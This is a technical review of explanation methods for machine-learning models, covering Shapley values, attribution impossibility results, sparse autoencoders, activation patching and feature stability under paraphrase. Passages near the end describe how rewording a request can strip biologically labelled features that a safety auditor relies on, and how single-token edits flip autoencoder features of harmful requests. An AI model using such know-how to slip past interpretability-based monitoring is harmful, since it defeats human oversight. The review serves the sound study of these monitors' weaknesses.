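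Rozenfeld and Janzing et al. both conclude that using conditional values instead of marginal ones is a mistake. Rozenfeld shows that for two features the conditional scores are the average of two causal analyses, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁, though possibly neither feature causes the other. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal values require the model to extrapolate but regards this as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation. That seems too optimistic for the thermometers, because no amount of real data will show what the model should do when x₁ and x₂ differ.

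I think the disagreement comes from an unavoidable choice between using only the model's behaviour on real data and also using its behaviour on inputs that never occur there. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ behave identically on real data, so a method that uses only this behaviour must explain them identically and can't show which thermometer the model uses. A method that distinguishes them must rely on behaviour that is never tested on real data. Restricting marginal values to the data surface, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes, still can't distinguish the two models when the features are exact copies, because the only inputs left are those with x₁ = x₂.

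The better kind of value therefore depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a thermometer breaks needs marginal values, while someone looking for discrimination may prefer conditional ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers want unused features to get credit for indirect influence while others find this paradoxical, and concludes that both kinds of value have serious problems. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still calls the choice unsettled.

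Conditional values are also harder to compute. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the distribution they require is usually unknown, and an approximation can reintroduce unrealistic inputs. With k = 1,000, filling in x₂ = 1.01 instead of 1 changes the output from 1 to 11. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, reports that marginal values remain popular because they are simpler to compute and have easy-to-use software. People may also find unrealistic queries easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

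### What a score implies about a nearby change

Difficulties also arise without correlated features. Suppose a model has one feature, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0). This score is 1 both for f(x) = x and for a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Yet raising x slightly above 1 increases the first function's output and decreases the second's.

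Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalise this to methods that are both complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Their central theorem fixes an input, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value. Choose any behaviour of the model on the interval and any number as the score. Some model then behaves in exactly that way and gets exactly that score from every complete and linear method. It follows that for any test that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours,

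specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the model has the second. For any such test, the two add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values of the feature outside the small interval, and a class of possible models rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions that bend where needed. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that scores are useless for the models that training typically produces, or for a user who knows more about the model than its scores. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which reliably detects whether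 the output is sensitive to a small enough change.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising the feature increased the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

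The first of these tests puts SHAP at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the theorem. The test treats a higher score as evidence that raising the feature increases the output. But SHAP compares each value with the average, so in a linear model a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value gets a negative score, even though raising the feature increases the output. A user who knew the average could correct for this. The test still reflects how people interpret scores when they read the sign directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that takes a similar approach.

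Their alternative is to ask the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature, they show that n queries can detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and without false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. Direct queries are no protection against a model that recognises synthetic inputs, though, unless the altered inputs look real.

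### When the party being explained supplies the explanation

A developer debugging a model wants the explanation to be right, while a bank that has to justify a rejection to the applicant wants an explanation that nobody can contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the developer's context cooperative and the bank's adversarial. They argue that the bank can get a convenient explanation without building a deceptive model.

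They identify four choices that the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data the method compares the applicant with. Each choice can be defensible on its own. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for the two. On a credit dataset, a common kind of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each describing a different change that would have reversed the decision. The bank could choose which to report.

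The choice of reference data can reduce a feature's SHAP score to zero. In the bank example, suppose the model codes women as −1 and men as 1, with the weight of 0.9 on sex. If half of the reference applicants are women, the average is 0 and a woman's marginal SHAP score for sex is 0.9 × (−1 − 0) = −0.9. If the bank compares her only with other women, the average is −1 and her score is 0. The bank has still computed SHAP correctly, and the discriminatory model is unchanged.

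To check the bank's explanations, an outside examiner has to be able to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner should then ignore the explanations and test the decisions, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chose. Such a test would have exposed the models of Slack and colleagues, whose decisions on real cases were openly discriminatory. Even full access to the code and training data would not settle which explanation is correct, since several explanation methods and settings may be equally reasonable.

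This advice is good for a regulator but of little use to a rejected applicant, who has one decision, one explanation and no access to the model. Bordt and colleagues suggest that applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to get a limited version of the examiner's evidence, but acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish through queries.

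Their claim that explanations become useless once an examiner has access seems too strong. The examiner can compute attributions and use them to choose which decisions to test first. The bank's own explanation can also be informative if it goes against the bank's interests. A bank has no reason to invent a high score for sex, so a high score deserves investigation, but a low score proves very little.

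## Explanations of internal parts that also appear in random networks

Several methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers with full access to a model use these methods to explain its internal parts instead of scoring its inputs. They produce explanations such as "this direction in layer 12 represents deadlines" or "these components find the repeated name". Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the internal part and watching the output, so it can seem like better evidence than a saliency map.

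### How researchers explain internal parts

A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early studies often inspected single neurons by hand. Researchers commonly label a neuron by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common, but the label can depend on the collection of texts they use. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2a + b, where a measures how legalistic a text is and b how French it is. The top texts are all contracts in a collection of English documents, but all French in a collection of English and French novels. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found such conflicts between datasets in 2021.

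Newer methods look for information spread over many neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations of one layer to predict some property of the text, such as whether a review is positive. If the probe is accurate, that layer contains information about the property.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It rewrites the activations x as a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

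z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets most entries of z to zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where a larger λ more strongly favours a z with few nonzero entries. Each entry of z is an internal feature. The encoder, W_enc, determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder, W_dec, gives its direction in activation space. People or language models then label the feature by reading texts that activate it.

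Activation patching tests whether a part affects the output. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activations of one component, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

### The dead salmon and the null model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise give about 500 positive results.

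The salmon is a null model, like the networks with random weights that researchers use to test saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the random network produced some activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

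Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success has another cause. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random invertible matrix R. If the weights w predict the property from x, then the weights (R⁻¹)ᵀw predict it equally well from Rx, because the two matrices cancel. Real layers are more complicated, but a random one can still preserve much of its input. An accurate probe therefore shows that information about the property is still present at that layer, but doesn't show that the model computed the property.

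The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. Apply the same method to B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for three probing tasks with B = 100. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random versions. The third task used a small model called Pythia to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Its word embeddings, the input to the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

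The random networks also contained information about sentiment, so the probe gave no good evidence that BERT's layers had added any. This doesn't mean that BERT lacks such information. The paper's statement that no dead salmons can remain after this test is a little too strong, because its own guarantee allows each test up to a 5% chance of a false positive. Anyone who tests many layers therefore also has to correct for the number of tests.

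### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random language models and found apparently interpretable features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead leave the language model unchanged and randomize parts of the autoencoder.

They first used artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered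 almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder can reconstruct the data without finding the features. Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the true ones. For any given activation, the 20 closest have an average cosine c of about 0.28 with it. If we add them up and rescale the sum, it explains a share of

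20c² / (20c² + 1 − c²) ≈ 0.63

A dictionary that has learned nothing can explain over 60% of the variance, just because it has so many directions to choose from.

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, and compared them with three restricted versions:

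- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the features stay random, apart from a learned threshold, and the decoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started.

The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model wrote a label for a feature, and another used the label to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. The probing test measured how well a single feature predicted a property, such as the language of a text. In the editing test, the researchers swapped feature values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

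In the main result, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three of these scores. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
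|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse than the frozen one at probing. The frozen decoder's directions also depended partly on the data, because the researchers sampled them to match the correlations among real activations.

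The scores also look closer than they are because they don't start from zero. Guessing gets 0.5 on probing. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing also gets 0.5. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, so we can learn almost nothing about any of them from those results. The fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate how well the baselines did when they say they "match" it.

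The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction move about 37 degrees from its random start, d₀. The direction can become 0.8d₀ + 0.6u, where u is learned in training and can be any direction perpendicular to d₀. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random start within 37 degrees of a given feature is negligible. This rules out learning the feature exactly, but the decoder can still learn a good part of it. When they tightened the limit to 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but a direction could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a real feature.

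Both decoder baselines also have fully trained encoders. Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the proper null model for these tests. It did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Yet those features had random activation patterns, so a readable label alone isn't evidence that a feature was learned. Among tens of thousands of random directions in a real language model's activations, some will line up with a topic by chance.

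Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and the evidence supports that criticism. But because frozen versions of TopK also scored well on real activations, they go further and infer that its success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple set-up. If these tests can't detect whether an autoencoder has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

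Another way to check is to train the autoencoder again and see whether the same features return. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several other scores were similar. But only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature from the largest run. To judge the 29%, we would need to know how well two runs on the full 500 million tokens match each other. Still, a feature found in one of the smaller runs may not appear in the next.

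### Patching along a direction the model does not use

Activation patching intervenes on the model, so it should be harder to fool. Makelov and colleagues show how it can mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, replace only the part of B's activations that lies along v:

patched = act_B + (vᵀact_A − vᵀact_B) · v

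One example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose we now patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and their parts along the direction differ by 2/√2. The patch therefore adds (2/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the direction stored x. Patching h₃ also gives 3, but the network normally computes its output without h₁ or h₂. The patch added part of the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to h₂, which does affect it but is normally 0. Replacing all of h₁ and h₂ with their values from x = 3 gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves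 the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to someone, the model usually predicts "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had traced this to attention heads, components that move information between words. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8, a component that processes each word separately, seemed to have no significant role.

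They ran distributed alignment search on the MLP and on the residual stream, the running total of all components' outputs. This method trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They then removed the part of each direction that the next matrix multiplication turns into zero. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. In the table, the shift is the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

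| Patched activations | Shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same without its ineffective part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same without its ineffective part | 128% | 63% |

The MLP results resemble those from the small network. Replacing one direction has a sizeable effect, replacing the whole component has none, and the effect mostly disappears without the part of the direction that shouldn't matter. The residual stream direction passes the same check. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject the method, but recommend further evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

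### The reply

The developers of distributed alignment search object to the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the check to h₃, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Removing its ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this vector has only a fifth of the original effect, so the output would rise from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. By this check, h₃ would count as an illusion too.

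However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and they use (0, 0.4, 0.2) without scaling it. With scaling, the hidden state becomes (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is 3, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it makes it smaller. Even with scaling, the check can't distinguish h₃ from (1, 1, 0) in this network, because removing the ineffective part of (1, 1, 0) leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1), and so it passes too.

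More generally, they argue that which direction the network "uses" depends on how we describe its hidden state. We can split the hidden state into parts along the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each scaled to length 1. These parts contribute x, −x and x to the output, and the function doesn't determine which positive term is the real copy and which one the negative term cancels. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network that a good method should discover.

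Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, where they call the distinction artificial. For GPT-2, they answer that a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components. They also argue that their illusion should be possible in almost any MLP between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs contain real copies of the information that exactly cancel. Their reading of the GPT-2 case seems the better one, though it rests on a judgment of plausibility.

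Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence, because the MLP direction changed only 4% of the answers, which they would count as finding nothing. In their own experiments, a direction changed about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the facts. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that produces half of the shift matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The MLP direction might have misled a researcher who measured the shift, but not one who counted changed answers.

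Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also show that patching one direction is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights, which could explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of using the direction as an explanation, but it also shows how easily the method can produce such directions.

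### Why several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the causes of such failures into four:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random starting weights or the number of tests, as with the uncorrected correlations.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for instance when a single direction has to stand for something the model spreads over several.
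- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as treating an accurate probe as evidence that the model computes the property.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these and traces it to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means the observations are too few or too weak to distinguish between explanations. It mainly affects probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attribution. Overdetermination means the model contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the model.

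In a small example of overdetermination, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Researchers often define a circuit as a set of parts that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is switched off. By this definition {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if we set either node to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, and only {A, B} predicts this for both nodes.

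Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many circuits remained even after they required both accuracy and minimal size. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that causal abstraction can also explain random networks. This approach, which includes distributed alignment search, looks for a way to map a network's activations to the steps of a simple algorithm. If the activations still contain the whole input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's steps itself, much as a probe can extract a property from a random layer.

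Underspecification calls for restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simpler probes or maps, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. In a large model, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

Its claim that non-identifiability is the common root of these failures doesn't fit every case. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the artificial data with equally common features, so the data did determine them. The other three autoencoders failed for a different reason, and the reconstruction measure didn't reveal it.

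In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on the mismatch between claims and evidence. A sparse autoencoder and the labels for its features provide only observations. A circuit experiment shows the effect of an intervention on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only one or that the behaviour requires it. The team compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for each and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This figure depends on how readers interpret words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it measures ambiguity more than error.

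### Is it enough to predict and control?

A pragmatic answer is that none of this matters if the explanation works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. By that standard, patching along (1, 1, 0) is a good method, because it can set the output to any value we choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also pragmatic, treating explanations as simplified models for answering chosen questions.

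This removes some disputes that may have no answer, such as which term in x − x + x is the real copy, and discourages reliance on measures that only look relevant. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and measured both how well labels fitted their features and how well the features could steer the model's writing. The rank correlation was 0.30, meaning that in a random pair the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the association disappeared. Someone who wants to control a model should therefore test how well the features steer it rather than rely on readable labels.

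But success on the tested cases may not last. Suppose an engineer deletes h₁ from the small network to save memory. The output is still x for every input, so no ordinary test would detect the change. The hidden state is now (0, 0, x), and patching along (1, 1, 0) does nothing, while patching h₃ works as before. Joshi and colleagues list comparable failures in real models, including probes that stop working on new kinds of data and edits that fail when the prompt is reworded. They argue that practical success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test and fail later.

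In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) regard prediction and control as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding how models learn, since a curve fitted to past results can predict well and explain nothing. Even if the aim is practical use rather than understanding, a test needs a null model, because a score of 0.73 for editing means little until we know what partly random features score.

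The pragmatic standard is sound if the tests include whatever the user intends to do. Suppose a safety team wants to stop the behaviour in the network with two copies, A and B. The circuit {A} predicts every output correctly, and setting A to 1 reliably turns the behaviour on. But disabling A doesn't stop the behaviour, because B keeps it going.

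## Whether internal features survive a change of wording

A label such as "deadlines" describes a feature of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, not a part of the language model. These are separate networks that approximate parts of the model. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, while the transcoder uses sparse features to imitate what one component, usually an MLP, does to them. Anyone who uses the labels to explain the model assumes that the approximation also holds on texts unlike those the autoencoder or transcoder was trained on. One way to check is to reword a text without changing its meaning and see whether the same features stay active.

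### A match on the training data

Suppose an MLP computes |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and researchers train its transcoder only on positive inputs. The transcoder can get every training example right with the single feature ReLU(x). But at x = −0.5 this transcoder would return 0, while the MLP returns 0.5.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a transcoder trained to imitate the absolute value function on many coordinates normally learned the right features. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that responded specifically to that input. This let it represent a common input with fewer active features, although the function has no special case for that input. Penalizing differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the function's largely removed the extra feature.

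### Overlap under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested nine stand-ins for five small open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, using the Jaccard index:

J = (features in both lists) / (features in either list)

If 15 of the 20 features stay and 5 new ones replace the rest, the two lists together contain 25 distinct features, so J = 15/25 = 0.6. If only 10 stay, J = 10/30 ≈ 0.33.

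The researchers took sentences from a standard text collection, chose from each a word with several meanings, and examined the features active on that word. The mildest of three paraphrases replaced one earlier word with a dictionary synonym. The medium one replaced all the content words before the chosen word. For the strongest, a language model rephrased the sentence. The table gives some of the results for the mildest and strongest paraphrases.

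| Stand-in | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, average layer | Rephrased, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

An index of 0.27 means that GPT-2's autoencoder kept eight or nine of its 20 features, while 0.70 means that the transcoder kept 16 or 17. Because both explain the same model on the same sentences, much of this difference probably comes from the stand-ins. Transcoders aren't more stable in general, since the autoencoder is the more stable of the two for Gemma 2 2B. Ladner and Althoff write that the overlap falls by 73% for the mildest paraphrases and 95% for the strongest, but those figures are for GPT-2's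 autoencoder, the least stable of the nine.

The table also reports the overlap for points found by a search, not for pairs of real sentences. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of its paraphrases and took the smallest box containing them all, in which each coordinate can take any value between its lowest and its highest. They then searched this box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also includes (0, 1), which neither of them produces. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the search can choose among an enormous number of combinations that may not correspond to any sentence, and real paraphrases may keep many more features than the table shows.

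The paper's main example is a request that asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features on the word "culture" had biological labels. The researchers describe a safety auditor who would block the request because of these labels but let a paraphrase through. The permitted changes were as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and at the worst point the search found in the resulting box of activation values, none of the four biological features was still in the top eight. But the paper doesn't give a sentence that produces those values.

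### Evidence from actual texts

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether deliberate edits to a text can change its features. The study used autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, and four kinds of text: harmful requests, business news, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the end, where they should reflect the meaning of the text. Their search could replace or add one token. In each of several rounds, it used gradients to pick promising tokens, tried a batch of them and kept the best.

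Changing one token left only about 20% to 30% of the original features active. It could also make a text's features overlap more with those of an unrelated text. Replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request about insider trading raised the share of features in common with a question about analogue watches from 29% to 58%. The researchers could switch more than 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when they tried to turn a feature off.

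Many of these edits change the meaning, though. One attack put the programming term "UITableView" into a headline about the retailer Office Depot, and a faithful explanation should change after such an edit. Replacing words with ordinary synonyms is a fairer test. When another language model chose the synonyms, 66% to 73% of the features stayed (a Jaccard index of roughly 0.5 to 0.6). None of these swaps turned off the strongest features the researchers had selected, so a reader looking only at a few of the strongest features would notice less change than the percentages suggest.

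Weak features are easier to lose because many autoencoders have a cutoff. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features active, so a tiny change can push a weak one out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this in GPT-2 with real paraphrases. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature fell from 128th, the last active place, to 155th although the sentence's content had not changed. Rare features dropped out most often. In the widest autoencoder, they stayed active 58.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for common ones.

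Raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but lowered the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7% on average. Huang and colleagues then trained autoencoders to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points, but it made almost no difference for a Gemma model. Ladner and Althoff's top-20 list also has a cutoff, so if the features in 20th and 21st place swap, the index counts one as lost even if both scores barely changed.

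Features with good labels can also be unstable. The random baselines showed that a readable label isn't evidence that an autoencoder learned the feature, and a label also doesn't show when the feature fails to respond. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, since people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Most features did well, but the researchers had excluded rare ones, which are the least stable in the GPT-2 results.

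### Certifying a match over a whole set

Tests on individual texts can't rule out a worse text that nobody tried. Ladner and Althoff therefore define a match over a set H of activations. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on H if

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For a transcoder, the condition is |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ. To prove such a bound, a program called a verifier calculates with the whole set at once. It replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus a margin of error wide enough to cover the function everywhere in the set.

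The absolute value example shows how this works. For x between −0.5 and 1,

2x/3 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 2x/3 + 1/3

−x/3 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −x/3 + 1/3

The MLP is the sum of the two functions and the transcoder is ReLU(x) alone, so their difference lies between −x/3 − 1/3 and −x/3 + 2/3. It therefore can't exceed 5/6 in size on the set. The true maximum is ½, at x = −0.5. The verifier's bound of 5/6 is too high because the verifier treats the margins for ReLU(x) in the two networks as unrelated, although they cancel exactly.

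An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum difference. If it tries x = −0.3 and stops, it has shown that the networks can differ by at least 0.3, but they may differ by more at an input it didn't try. Together, the two methods place the maximum between 0.3 and 0.83. For the overlap of features, we want to know the minimum instead, so an attack gives an upper bound, and only a verifier can guarantee a lower bound.

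For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff certified a typical bound below 1, about as large as the changes they saw in the model's own activations. The bounds were much larger in later layers, but the differences found by attacks grew too, so the verifier's imprecision can't fully explain the increase.

The researchers then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the difference set. The median certified bound fell by about 90%, to about 50, but the bound was still above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. The retrained autoencoder also appears to match unaltered sentences less well. When the researchers allowed each coordinate to change by only 0.01 and retrained for sets of that size, the median bound was 30, compared with 11 for the original autoencoder.

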